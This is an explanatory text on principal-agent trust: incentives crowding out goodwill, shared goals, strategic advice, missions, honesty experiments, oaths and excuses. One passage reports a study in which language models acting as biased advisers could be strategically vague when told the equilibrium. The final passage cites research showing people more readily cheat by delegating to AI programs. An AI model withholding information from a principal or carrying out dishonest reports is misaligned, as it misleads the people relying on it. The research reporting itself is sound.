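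Payment can also make good conduct weaker evidence of good motives. In a second model by Bénabou and Tirole (2006), people do good partly so that others will think well of them. When good conduct also earns money, observers can't tell whether someone acted out of kindness or greed, so it improves the person's image less. Carpenter and Myers found some support for this among American volunteer firefighters. Small payments led those who cared little about their image to turn out to more fires, but had no effect on those who cared about it.

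Experimenters still have trouble telling these explanations apart. Kranton (2017), in *The Devil is in the Details*, observes that most research shows that incentives can make conduct worse but not why, and urges economists to study local customs and institutions more closely.

### How often does it happen?

An incentive that weakens goodwill can still improve conduct, but a small one may do the principal more harm than good. Suppose an agent in the entrusting game would feel guilt equivalent to losing 12 if it betrayed the principal. The temptation is 10, so it is honest. She then introduces a fine that costs a betrayer 4 on average. The agent now sees betrayal as something it can pay for, and its guilt falls to 5. Guilt and the fine total 9, which is less than the temptation, so it betrays her. A fine averaging 6 would have kept it honest despite the loss of guilt.

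In Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala's experiment with 192 German students, a large bonus for the highest contributor raised contributions to a common project but reduced the part that self-interest could not explain. Without the bonus, students contributed 37 units, 12 more than purely selfish students would have. With it, they contributed 53 units, only 3 more than purely selfish students would have. Looking only at total contributions would have hidden this decline.

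Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed fifty experiments that allowed this kind of comparison. Incentives strengthened people's social motives in about three in ten, but weakened them more often. These figures do not show how often crowding out happens in ordinary life, because most of the experiments involved sharing or cooperation, where people have social motives for an incentive to affect. When a supermarket cuts the price of soap, shoppers have few such motives for the discount to weaken.

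The damage may outlast the incentive, as it seems to have done in Haifa. In one experiment in the review, people who had played under an incentive scheme contributed 26 per cent less after it ended than people who had never played under one. Removing a fine may therefore not restore the behaviour that came before it.

Fines can also strengthen good motives. Juan Camilo Cárdenas had Colombian villagers play a game in which they drew on a shared resource, and they took 44 per cent less than selfish players would have. When they faced a small fine for taking too much, they took 55 per cent less than selfish players would have under the same fine. Raising the fine had almost no further effect, so the villagers seem to have treated it as a reminder of their common interest more than as a cost.

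A fine may also work better when the people subject to it chose it. In an experiment by Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld, a mild fine for contributing too little had no significant effect when the experimenters imposed it, but people complied much more when they had voted for it. They may have inferred from a vote in favour that their peers disapproved of free-riding, which they could not infer from a fine imposed from outside.

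## Do shared goals make an agent trustworthy?

Wages, bonds and fines leave the agent's own aims as they are. If the agent already wants what the principal wants, she may not need them. We can measure how far it shares her goal by the weight, w, that it puts on her payoff relative to its own. An agent with a weight of 0 ignores her, and an agent with a weight of 1 values a gain to her as much as a gain to itself. In the entrusting game, honouring trust is then worth 20 + 20w to the agent and betraying it is worth 30, so the agent honours trust if

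20 + 20w ≥ 30, or w ≥ 1/2.

(At exactly 1/2 the agent is indifferent. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, calls it the "benevolence hypothesis" to assume that an indifferent agent does what is best for the principal. A tiny bonus for honesty would make the assumption unnecessary.)

Giving the agent half of the principal's payoff has the same effect, but when the agent cares about her, she keeps all 20. Its concern also works when nobody can find out what it did, and is as strong in the last round as in the first.

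Large temptations are more of a problem. To prevent betrayal, the agent's weight on the principal's payoff must be at least the temptation divided by what she loses from betrayal. If the payoff from betrayal rises from 30 to 100, the temptation is 80 and she still loses only 20, so the agent would have to care four times as much about her money as about its own. An agent with a weight of 1 would take the 100, because it prefers a combined payoff of 100 to one of 40. An agent can therefore care about someone's welfare and still betray her.

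### Teams with a single goal

In *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), the economist Jacob Marschak examined what problems remain if everyone in an organisation wants exactly the same thing. He later developed the theory with Roy Radner. *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006) quotes their definition of a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests". Radner (2018) adds that the members also share beliefs, but make different decisions and may have different information. Team members cooperate automatically because they share all their interests, as Pratt and Zeckhauser point out in *Incentive-Based Decentralization*, and only the difficulty of sharing information holds them back.

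Suppose Anna and Ben run two sales offices for the same factory and care only about its profit. Each has an even chance of getting an order today, worth 10. The factory can fill one order at a cost of 2, but a second needs overtime and costs 12. If Anna and Ben can't talk, they do best to accept every order, which earns 5.5 a day on average. If they can phone each other, they can turn down the second order and earn an average of 6. They should make the call if it costs less than 0.5, and otherwise put up with an occasional loss on a second order. An owner who noticed such a loss might suspect one of them of chasing commission, although both had done their best for the factory.

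### Shared results and private effort

The members of most real teams share the result of their work but not the effort. Suppose an extra hour of work adds $10 to a partnership's income, and the partner who works it values the lost free time at $6. A sole owner would work the hour because they would keep all $10. One of two equal partners would receive only $5, and one of ten only $1, so neither would work it, even though all the partners would be better off if everyone did.

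*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies this free-rider problem and shows that if members can see only their total output and always divide all of it among themselves, no way of dividing it makes everyone work the efficient amount. Border's (2004) notes of the same name explain why. Suppose everyone is working the efficient amount and one member eases off slightly, so that output falls by 1. The effort saved is also worth about 1, because otherwise the original amount would not have been efficient. To deter this, the sharing rule has to cut that member's pay by at least 1. Since nobody knows who eased off, it has to cut everyone's pay by at least 1. In a team of five, total pay would have to fall by at least 5, but it falls by only 1 because the members divide all the remaining output.

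The team can solve the problem if it is willing to give up some of its output. Suppose two members can produce 100 between them, and each would need 30 to make up for the effort involved. If each gets 40 when output reaches 100 and nothing when it falls short, a member who shirks avoids effort worth at most 30 but loses 40. The remaining 20 can go to an owner who does none of the work. Holmstrom concluded that firms that partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships. The members have to trust the owner, though, because the owner can keep all the output if it falls short. An accident that reduced output to 99 would raise the owner's share from 20 to 99.

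Concern for one another can also solve the problem. In a partnership of two, a partner will work the extra hour if she gives the other's income a weight of at least 0.2, since 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6. With ten partners the required weight is about 0.56, and it stays below 0.6 however large the partnership. But each partner has to care that much about every other partner, which seems more likely in a family firm than in a partnership of five hundred.

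### Advice from someone who wants a little more

An agent may agree with the principal about almost everything and still want slightly more of something than she does. Suppose a hospital ward needs a budget between 0 and 1 million dollars, with every figure equally likely. The head of the ward knows the right figure, but the hospital's director, who sets the budget, does not. The director wants the budget to match the right figure, while the head always wants 50,000 dollars more. For each of them, the loss is the square of the difference between the budget that is set and the one they want.

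The head can't credibly report the exact figure. If the director believed him, he would add 50,000, and if she subtracted 50,000 to compensate, he would add 100,000. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that an adviser in this position in effect reports only a range that contains the true figure.

Let b be the head's bias as a fraction of the whole scale, here 1/20. If the true figure lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges, he has to be indifferent between the budgets that the two messages would produce. Otherwise he would misreport figures close to the boundary. It follows that each range is wider than the one below it by 4b. Since the ranges have to fit between 0 and 1, the head can send j distinct messages only if

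b < 1/(2j(j − 1)).

The head can therefore send two different messages only if the bias is below 1/4, three if it is below 1/12 and four if it is below 1/24. At 1/20, he can send three. "Low" means a figure below about 133,000 dollars, "medium" means one from there up to about 467,000, and "high" means anything above that. The director sets the budget at the middle of the range he reports, which is about 67,000, 300,000 or 733,000. Once the bias reaches 1/4, his messages give her no information, and she sets the budget at 500,000 every time.

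She could instead let the head set the budget himself. He would overspend by exactly 50,000 dollars, so her expected squared loss would be (1/20)², or 0.0025. If she sets the budget using his advice, the loss is about 0.016, more than six times as much, which is equivalent to a typical error of about 126,000 dollars. The next table follows from the loss formula in Jain and Roy's *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026).

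| Bias b | Distinct messages | Principal's loss with advice | Principal's loss if she delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.0004 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 1 (uninformative) | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | 1 (uninformative) | 0.083 | 0.090 |

In this example, delegation is better than asking for advice whenever advice is informative, and it stays better up to a bias of about 0.29. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a principal does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to ask for advice, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme. But *Accept or Reject* (Sørensen) finds that advice and delegation lead to the same outcome when the principal can only accept or reject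 a project and knows nothing about it herself.

These results assume that the adviser exploits whatever the principal believes. In the laboratory, people often reveal more than the theory predicts, and language models reveal a great deal more. In *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), eight models played the biased adviser. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information), they averaged 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, excluding one model that often ignored the required format. The most informative equilibrium reaches only 0.18. The models typically reported the true figure plus their bias, so anyone who knew the bias could subtract it. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. But when told how many ranges the equilibrium had, the more advanced models often named a correct range, so they were capable of being strategically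 vague. A principal who relies on such candour has to know how biased the adviser is, and is relying on a habit that the models' payoffs in the game don't support.

### Missions

Many organisations have a purpose beyond profit, such as curing patients or electing a candidate, and their workers may share it. Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak argued in 2005 that workers who share their organisation's mission will work hard for ordinary pay, while other workers need bonuses or piece rates. Organisations can therefore spend less on incentives by hiring people who agree with their aims.

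The effect of shared goals is hard to measure because people choose where they work, and those who join a charity may be hard workers anyway. In *Motivating Agents*, Carpenter and Gong (2013) avoided this problem by randomly assigning students to work for the Obama or the Romney campaign during the 2012 American presidential election. They surveyed students about their politics, and about two weeks later began bringing them to a laboratory, where they were assigned to a campaign and prepared letters to independent voters in Ohio. All of them were paid a basic wage, and some also received 50 cents or a dollar per letter.

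Students who worked for their own party's candidate completed 72 per cent more letters than those who worked for the opposing party's. As Besley and Ghatak's theory predicts, piece rates raised output more among the mismatched students (86 per cent) than among the matched ones (13 per cent), which closed more than two-thirds of the gap. Most of the gap came from opposition to the mission rather than enthusiasm for it. Compared with students who had no strong political preferences, matched students produced about a quarter more and mismatched students 43 per cent less. An employer may therefore gain more by avoiding people who object to its mission than by looking for people devoted to it. However, few jobs divide people as sharply as a presidential campaign. Carpenter and Gong chose one partly for that reason, since hardly anyone would object to working for a cancer charity.

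In *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance*, Khan (2023) tested whether an employer can strengthen its existing workers' sense of mission. He worked with the government in Haripur, a district of Pakistan, where community health workers had secure jobs and flat pay. Their managers did not monitor whether they made the monthly home visits that were their main duty. Khan randomly assigned the workers, who served 710 communities, to different programmes. Some attended three monthly sessions in which they watched the district's health officer explain the mission and then discussed it. Others could earn a bonus of up to 2.9 per cent of their salary for visiting more households. A third group got both, and a control group got neither. Every month, surveyors asked ten randomly chosen households in each community whether a health worker had visited.

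| Programme | Households visited in a month | Change in other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | n/a |
| Mission sessions | 41.0% | +0.125 standard deviations |
| Bonus for visits | 45.0% | No clear change |
| Both | 42.4% | +0.135 standard deviations |

The bonus paid workers for visits and increased visits more than the mission sessions did, but only the sessions improved other duties, such as checks on pregnant women and children. Vaccination rates rose in the groups that attended mission sessions but not in the group that received only the bonus. The sessions came with refresher training, so Khan gave another group the training alone, and it had no significant effect on visits. Workers who attended the sessions did not think their managers were watching them more closely, so fear is an unlikely explanation for the improvement. A stronger sense of mission improved the work but did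 not make the workers reliable, since the average household in the mission group still had less than a 50% chance of a visit in any month.

A principal can also take advantage of an agent's devotion. *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives* reports laboratory experiments in which agents worked harder when their effort produced a donation to charity, whether or not they had chosen the charity. Principals who did not care about the mission exploited this, but in a similar experiment by Leonie Gerhards, which Carpenter and Gong summarise, principals did not realise that they could pay motivated agents less.

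### Belonging to a group

People may also adopt a group's goals because they see themselves as members of it. George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton argued in 2005 that an employer whose workers identify with the organisation can rely less on performance pay. The students in Carpenter and Gong's experiment already had an identity of this kind in their political loyalties. Creating one from scratch is harder. Carpenter and Gong cite an experiment by Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman to illustrate how difficult it is to give teammates a common mission in a laboratory.

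Group identity may also help in a way that concern for other people's payoffs does not. Suppose two colleagues have to choose separately between an old software system and a better new one. Each gets 20 if both choose the new one, 10 if both choose the old one, and nothing if they choose differently. Even if they care deeply about each other, they may both choose the old system because each expects the other to. Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed theories of "team reasoning" to explain how people avoid this. A team reasoner asks which combination of choices would be best for the team and then does her part, which here means choosing the new system. This is risky with a partner who doesn't reason the same way. In a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the entrusting game, a team reasoner cooperates because mutual cooperation gives the pair the most, but she gets nothing if the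 other player defects.

### Recognising a motivated agent

If shared goals make agents more reliable, a principal should look for agents who share hers. *Do agents care for the mission of their job?* describes a field experiment in which a social mission motivated only a small group of the workers assigned to it, while workers who chose the mission-oriented job performed much better. How workers are selected may therefore matter more than the mission itself.

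A betrayer gains more from being trusted than an honest agent does, so it has a stronger reason to seem motivated. If a display of devotion, such as a year of volunteering, is equally hard for both, the betrayer will do more of it to win the principal's trust. As in the reputation models, it can keep pretending until a betrayal is worth more to it than its reputation.

A better test is to offer terms that selfish agents would turn down. Suppose people could earn 100 elsewhere, and a charity's mission is worth 15 to those who share it. If the charity offers a wage of 90, the job is worth 105 to those people and 90 to everyone else, so only people who share the mission apply. In an experiment by Sebastian Fehrler and Michael Kosfeld, also summarised by Carpenter and Gong, workers with a mission put in significantly more effort only when firms could screen them by offering less attractive pay.

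Low pay doesn't keep out thieves, however. If an employee of the charity could steal 20 without being caught, the job would be worth 110 to a dishonest applicant, more than to a devoted one. Becker and Stigler's remedy for theft was high pay, so a principal who needs devotion and honesty may not get both through the wage.

In *Hiring Intrinsically Motivated Agents* (2025), Leal tested how much employers value signs of good motives. Twenty people first took the role of workers. They divided tokens with a stranger, did some timed addition and then performed two jobs. In one of the jobs, each correct answer earned 10 points for the worker and 10 for the manager, while each question the worker skipped earned the worker 15 and the manager nothing. Another 96 people, acting as managers, saw how many tokens each worker had shared and how many sums they had got right, and put a value on hiring them.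 (Five of the twenty profiles they saw were artificial, and Leal analysed the responses of 78 managers.)

Even for this job, where workers earned more by skipping questions, managers valued one more correct sum about three times as much as one more shared token. Managers who had shared a lot themselves valued the two almost equally. Managers disagreed most about workers who were able but selfish. Twenty-one managers put a worker who had got every sum right and shared nothing in their top three, while 22 put that worker in their bottom five.

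Managers had good reason to care about ability, even if they worried about shirking, because an agent who finds the work difficult needs more goodwill to attempt it. A worker who always answers correctly will attempt the questions if she puts a weight of at least 1/2 on the manager's payoff, just as in the entrusting game. If she gets only eight in ten right, each attempt earns her and the manager an expected 8 points each, so she needs a weight of about 0.88 to give up the certain 15 points. At six in ten, she would have to put more weight on the manager's payoff than on her own.

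Sharing tokens was also an imperfect sign of goodwill. Each token shared took 5 points from the worker and gave 5 to the stranger, so someone who valued the stranger's points at three-quarters of their own would share nothing, yet might still work honestly. Leal's workers had little reason to appear more generous than they were, since their pay did not depend on the managers' opinions and they didn't know that managers would see what they had shared. Real job applicants know that employers are judging them. Leal cites research by Pat Barclay in which people used generosity to improve their chances of being chosen for a task, and a later study in which people became suspicious of generosity that might be strategic.

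### When a shared goal is not enough

Two people's goals can agree in ordinary conditions and diverge when conditions change. Jain and Roy describe a regional manager who advises headquarters on how much production capacity to build. She likes running a large division, so when demand is strong she wants to expand more than headquarters does. In their main example, she could credibly distinguish five levels of local readiness after news of weak demand, but could not credibly distinguish any after news of strong demand. Headquarters could therefore learn little from years of frank advice in a weak market about how frank she would be in a boom. Jain and Roy found that headquarters can sometimes do better by publishing a vaguer forecast, so that neither side knows exactly how much their goals differ.

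People with the same goal may also hold different beliefs, a possibility that Radner's definition of a team rules out. Suppose the agent can return a safe 20 to the principal or make an investment for her that pays 60 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent thinks the investment has an even chance of success, so it expects her to receive 30 on average. She thinks the chance is one in five, so she expects only 12. An agent that cares only about her money will invest against her wishes. A bonus linked to her final payoff would give it another reason to do so.

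An agent may also care about one part of the job more than the rest. In Khan's study, workers who had both the mission sessions and the bonus made fewer home visits than those who had only the bonus. They spent more time on visits about mothers' and children's health and went to households further away, even though this reduced their bonus. That was probably good for the community, but a manager who needed every household visited, perhaps to check for an infectious disease, might have preferred the workers who had only the bonus.

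A well-meaning agent can also be incompetent. In the entrusting game, the principal needs at least an even chance that the agent will deliver, and her payoff from a failure is the same whether the cause is malice or incompetence. Suppose she thinks an agent has an 80 per cent chance of meaning well and, if it does, a 60 per cent chance of succeeding. Each figure is above one half, but her chance of getting her 20 is only 48 per cent, so she should keep what she has.

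## Do ethical standards hold when no one is watching?

A nurse who dislikes a patient may still give him the full dose of an expensive drug, even if she could sell half of it without anyone knowing. It is enough that she thinks stealing medicine is wrong and would hate to do it, even if she doesn't share his goals or care much about him.

An internal ethical standard works like the private loss in Reiersen's model, which the agent suffers for breaking the standard even in secret. A loss of 10 is enough to deter a breach in the entrusting game, but a fixed loss no longer deters the agent once the temptation exceeds it.

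People differ in how strongly they resist lying. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, distinguish people who never lie, whatever the gain, people who lie whenever they gain from it, and people who lie once the gain exceeds some personal limit. Suppose a fifth of agents never lie, a fifth lie for any gain, and the limits of the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 50. At a temptation of 10, 68 per cent of agents are honest. At 30, only 44 per cent are, which is less than the half that a principal needs. She should trust a stranger from this population only while the temptation is below 25.

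### Does the cost grow with the temptation?

In the most common test of honesty, people roll a die in private and report the number, which determines their pay. Nobody can tell whether any one person lied, but researchers can compare a group's reports with the results expected if everyone were honest. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 429 versions of this test and similar ones, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On a scale where 0 means everyone reported honestly and 1 means everyone reported the highest-paying result, the average was 0.234. People therefore gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

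Many people apparently lie, but only a little. The average would be the same if 23 per cent of people always claimed the top payoff and the rest were honest, but when people reported many coin tosses in a row, fewer than one in twenty claimed to have won every time. People who rolled a die also reported the second-highest number more often than chance would predict.

Raising the possible gain from a few cents to 50 dollars did not change the average report. If each person had a fixed amount above which they would lie, more people should have lied as the gain grew. Perhaps lying for more money feels worse, or perhaps people were less sure that their roll was private and worried more about exposure when more money was at stake.

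Kajackaite and Gneezy tested the second explanation with 1,200 participants in San Diego. In one version, participants earned a prize of $1, $5, $20 or $50 if they reported rolling a five, and larger prizes did not produce more lies. In another, participants thought of a number before they rolled and then said whether the die had matched it, so nobody could expose a lie. More people lied in this version, and lying increased with the prize. Some of the honesty in ordinary die-roll experiments may therefore come from fear of exposure, which would not restrain an agent who knows the principal will never find out what they did.

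Averages can also hide people who respond to money in opposite ways. Benjamin Hilbig and Isabel Thielmann observed the same people at different stakes, including payoffs of more than 100 euros. Some cheated more as the payoff rose. Others cheated a little for small sums but tended to cheat less for larger ones. A third group cheated for almost any amount, and a fourth never cheated. *Monetary incentives and the contagion of unethical behavior* (Le Maux, Masclet and Necker, 2025) found less lying when payoffs were very high.

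### The lost wallets

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had assistants hand more than 17,000 "lost" wallets to employees at the counters of hotels, banks, museums, post offices and public offices in 40 countries. The assistants asked the employees to take care of the wallets and left. Each wallet was transparent and held a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held local money equivalent to 13.45 dollars.

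| Employees who wrote to the owner | No money | $13.45 | $94.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 countries | 40% | 51% | not tested |
| United States, United Kingdom and Poland | 46% | 61% | 72% |

The pattern was unexpected. A sample of Americans predicted that reporting would fall from 73 to 55 per cent as the money increased, and academic economists expected a slight fall. The researchers checked whether fear of being caught could explain the result, but security cameras, bystanders and differences in American lost-property law made no meaningful difference. Employees who reported wallets weren't keeping the cash either, since more than 98 per cent of the money came back in the wallets that the researchers collected.

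Cohn and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to concern for the owner. Employees were 9 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key, which is valuable only to its owner, than one without. They also propose that people dislike seeing themselves as thieves, and more so when the sum is larger. In surveys, people said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

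A simple example shows how more money can then produce more honesty. Suppose writing to the owner is a nuisance equivalent to losing 3, and the finder's concern for him is worth 2, so she ignores an empty wallet. If it holds 13, she would gain 16 by keeping it, counting the effort saved. But if she feels guilt equivalent to losing 1.2 for each unit kept, her guilt and her concern for the owner add up to 17.6, so she writes. Guilt that rises at least as fast as the gain can outweigh any temptation, whereas guilt that starts at 10 and rises by half the gain is too weak once the gain passes 20.

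An employee who ignores an empty wallet has avoided a chore rather than stolen anything, so the comparison with empty wallets partly measures willingness to make an effort. The rise from 61 to 72 per cent is better evidence of honesty, because both of those wallets contained money. But 94 dollars is a modest temptation for someone with a job at a bank or a hotel.

Later research has mainly challenged how the study measured honesty. Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement*, repeated it in China and checked whether they could get the wallets back. Few people had emailed the owner, but the researchers recovered about 78 per cent of the wallets. They argued that people in more collectivist regions tend to keep a wallet safe until its owner returns. In reply, Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn showed that the link with collectivism came from a statistical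 error. They found no significant link in any of the 4,400 versions of the analysis they ran without the error. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS* (2024), agreed about the error but did not judge the wider dispute.

The Chinese data confirmed that people were more likely to email about wallets with money in them. Fewer of these wallets came back complete, but this comparison is biased because nobody can take money from a wallet that has none.

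Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that ordinary people in China seldom use email. When they put a code on wallets that let the finder call the owner through the messaging app WeChat, finders reported 59.3 per cent of them, compared with 7 per cent of the moneyless wallets in the original study. The designs differed too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is a reason not to rank countries by email responses. Hung and colleagues also found in a survey that people were more likely to suspect a scam if a wallet was empty than if it held a lot of money, so suspicion could explain part of the effect of money.

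A smaller experiment also found more honesty at higher stakes. Sabater-Grande, Alguacil and Herranz-Zarzoso (2025), in *Economic dishonesty depending on the level of temptation*, deliberately overpaid some participants by 5 euros and others by 15 euros. Most kept quiet, but those overpaid by 15 euros were more honest about it. They may also have thought the university was more likely to notice the larger mistake.

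People can evidently become more reluctant to act dishonestly as the gain grows when the act feels like theft and the sums are modest. None of this evidence shows that their reluctance would keep growing if they could steal a client's life savings.

### Why do promises work?

A principal can try to make an agent feel worse about betrayal by asking for a promise. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested this in *Promises and Partnership* (2006), with a game much like the entrusting game. When agents could first send the principal a message, often a promise that nobody could enforce, the share who chose to honour trust rose from 44 to 67 per cent.

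Charness and Dufwenberg explained the effect by guilt. A promise leads the principal to expect more, and the agent would feel guilty about disappointing her. Suppose betrayal makes the agent feel 0.6 units of guilt for each unit the principal receives below what she expected. If she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the agent will honour her trust, she expects 12 and betrayal brings 7.2 units of guilt, which is less than the agent would gain by betraying her. If a promise raises her confidence to 90 per cent, she expects 18 and the guilt rises to 10.8, which is more than the gain, so the agent honours her trust.

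People may also dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects. An agent that only wants to avoid disappointing people can escape guilt by lowering their expectations, and will feel little obligation to a principal who never believed the promise. An agent that cares about keeping its word will still feel bound in both cases.

The two explanations are hard to separate because a promise usually changes expectations as well. Vanberg (2008) separated them in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* by switching partners. Pairs of students exchanged messages, and most promised to be generous if they became the decider. The decider could then keep 14 euros and leave the partner nothing, or take 10 euros and give the partner a five-in-six chance of 12. Before the decision, Vanberg gave half of the deciders a new partner. These deciders knew about the switch and could read what someone else had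 promised the new partner, but the new partner was unaware of the switch. Someone who had received a promise would therefore expect the same generosity with or without a switch.

| Decider who had made a promise | Chose the generous option | Estimate of partner's confidence (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Same partner | 73% | 0.80 |
| New partner, promised by someone else | 54% | 0.76 |
| New partner, promised nothing | 52% | 0.62 |

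Deciders who kept their partner were much more generous than those whose new partner had received a promise from someone else, although both groups thought their partners were about equally confident. Deciders with new partners thought that partners who had received a promise were clearly more confident than those who hadn't, but they were almost equally generous to both. Vanberg concluded that people value keeping their own promises for its own sake.

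In *Promises and Partner-Switch* (2020), Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa argue that Vanberg's test concerned informal agreements, because both sides had made promises, and that a one-sided promise may work differently. In *Promises and Expectations* (2017), Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer randomly varied how much people expected from a promise, and found that promisers kept their word more often when the other person expected more. Both motives probably play a part. A principal should therefore get the promise from the person who will do the work, and tell that person she is counting on it. She should not count on it too heavily, though, since more than a quarter of Vanberg's promisers broke their word for 4 euros.

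### What do oaths and codes achieve?

An oath is a more formal promise, often made to a profession or the public rather than to one person. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) ran the largest comparison of honesty oaths in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. They asked 44 experts to propose and select wordings, then tested 21 oaths on 21,506 British and American participants, who could earn more in an online game by evading tax. Ten significantly increased tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The other eleven had no clear effect.

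The researchers recommend oaths as a cheap measure, according to the BPS Research Digest. An oath that costs nothing may well be worth using to gain a few percentage points, but it rarely makes an unreliable agent reliable. If 45 per cent of agents would honour trust without an oath, a gain of 8 points would raise the share to 53 per cent, just above the half that a principal needs in the entrusting game. If only 30 per cent would, the same gain would bring the share to 38 per cent, which is still too low. The participants also played for small sums immediately after taking the oath, whereas a doctor may have to keep one for forty years.

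There is less evidence on professional oaths, and IESE's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) describes earlier results as mixed. Its examples from business are the MBA Oath, which graduates take voluntarily, and the Dutch Banker's Oath. Bankers who break the Dutch oath can face disciplinary proceedings, so any improvement in their conduct might come as much from control as from conscience.

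In 1993, Donald McCabe and Linda Klebe Treviño reported a survey of more than 6,000 students at 31 American institutions. Students at institutions with honour codes admitted to less cheating, but ethical standards may not explain the difference, because students choose where to study and most honour codes also come with penalties. Students' own cheating was more closely related to what they thought their peers did than to whether their institution had a code.

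A German church tax shows more clearly what people do without enforcement. Protestants in part of Bavaria owe their local church a small tax that depends on their income. They calculate the amount themselves, and the church traditionally took no action against those who did not pay. *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (Nadja Dwenger, Henrik Kleven, Imran Rasul and Johannes Rincke, 2016) compares what people paid with what they actually owed. About a fifth paid at least the full amount. Some paid exactly what they owed, which looks more like a sense of duty than a wish to give to the church.

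This is strong evidence that some people follow a standard without any threat, since a self-interested person would have paid nothing. It is also evidence that most people don't, even when the amount is small and the money goes to their own church.

### Are bankers less honest?

A profession can also weaken its members' standards. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal tested this in *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (2014). They asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results. Each winning toss was worth 20 dollars. Before tossing, half answered questions about their job and half about everyday matters such as watching television.

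Bankers who had been thinking about everyday matters reported winning 51.6 per cent of coin tosses, close to the 50 per cent expected from honest reporting. Those who had been thinking about their job reported winning 58.2 per cent, about what they would report if they lied about one losing toss in six. People from other industries did not become less honest when they thought about work. The researchers blamed the culture of banking rather than the character of bankers, who were honest when they were not thinking about their job.

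Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo (2019) then repeated the experiment with bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, and found no significant effect of thinking about the job. They concluded that banking cultures vary. The original researchers replied that banks with something to hide may refuse to take part, which would make the remaining ones look more honest. The same objection applies to the first study, because its bank also agreed to take part. The evidence therefore doesn't justify a general claim that bankers are dishonest at work.

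### Two findings that fell

For several years, popular advice on encouraging honesty was to remind people of their morals at the right moment. In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top before starting rather than at the bottom afterwards. One of their experiments used mileage that customers had reported to a car insurer. In 2020, the same researchers and two others published new experiments in which signing first made no difference. In 2021, the research blog *Data Colada* showed that someone had almost certainly fabricated the insurance data. The number of miles driven was spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 and then stopped abruptly, unlike real driving data. The journal retracted the 2012 paper that year.

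In *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008), Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely asked students to solve number puzzles and report their own scores. Those who had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments seemed to cheat less than those who had tried to recall ten books. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues (2018) organised a replication in which 19 laboratories tested 4,674 people. Those who had recalled the commandments claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 more puzzles than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance and is in the opposite direction to the original result.

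Both remedies assumed that people cheat because they aren't thinking about morality at the time. Caliari and Soraperra (2025), in *Dishonesty*, found that most people know in advance what they will do. About half of their participants sought a chance to cheat and took it, while 40 per cent didn't seek one and stayed honest when they had one anyway. Only 5 per cent would pay to avoid the temptation. A last-minute reminder can't do much to stop someone who has already decided to cheat. The successful oaths in Zickfeld's study also came just before the decision, but people had to make a commitment, which may be why the oaths worked better.

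### Excuses

People who cheat often still want to think of themselves as honest. An excuse lets them do so by making a particular act seem less wrong. If an agent's moral reluctance to betray someone has a strength of 15, it will resist a temptation of 10. A good excuse that weakens this reluctance by 40 per cent reduces it to 9, and the agent gives in. The agent still holds the same standard and may condemn the same conduct in others.

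People can give themselves an excuse by not finding out who will be hurt. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang let people choose between 6 dollars for themselves and 1 for a stranger, or 5 dollars each. The equal split was chosen by 14 of 19 people (74 per cent). In another version, people knew what they would earn themselves but had to click a button to learn what the stranger would get. Clicking was free, but 44 per cent did not do it. When the payoffs turned out to be the same as in the first version, only 6 of 16 people (38 per cent) chose the equal split.

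Those groups were tiny, but later experiments support the finding. *Ignorance by Choice* (Linh Vu and colleagues, 2023) combined studies with more than 6,500 participants and found that 40 per cent avoided free information about how their decision would affect someone else. Some people are therefore generous only when they can't easily avoid learning how their choice affects others.

Delegation also gives people an excuse for selfishness. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber (2010) found that strangers received less money when people hired someone else to divide it than when people divided it themselves. Those who delegated could choose someone likely to be selfish without making the selfish decision themselves.

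Computer programs can play the same role. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues report die-roll experiments in which about 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the numbers themselves. When they could instead tell a program how far to favour profit over accuracy, without having to tell it to lie, only 12 to 16 per cent chose full honesty.

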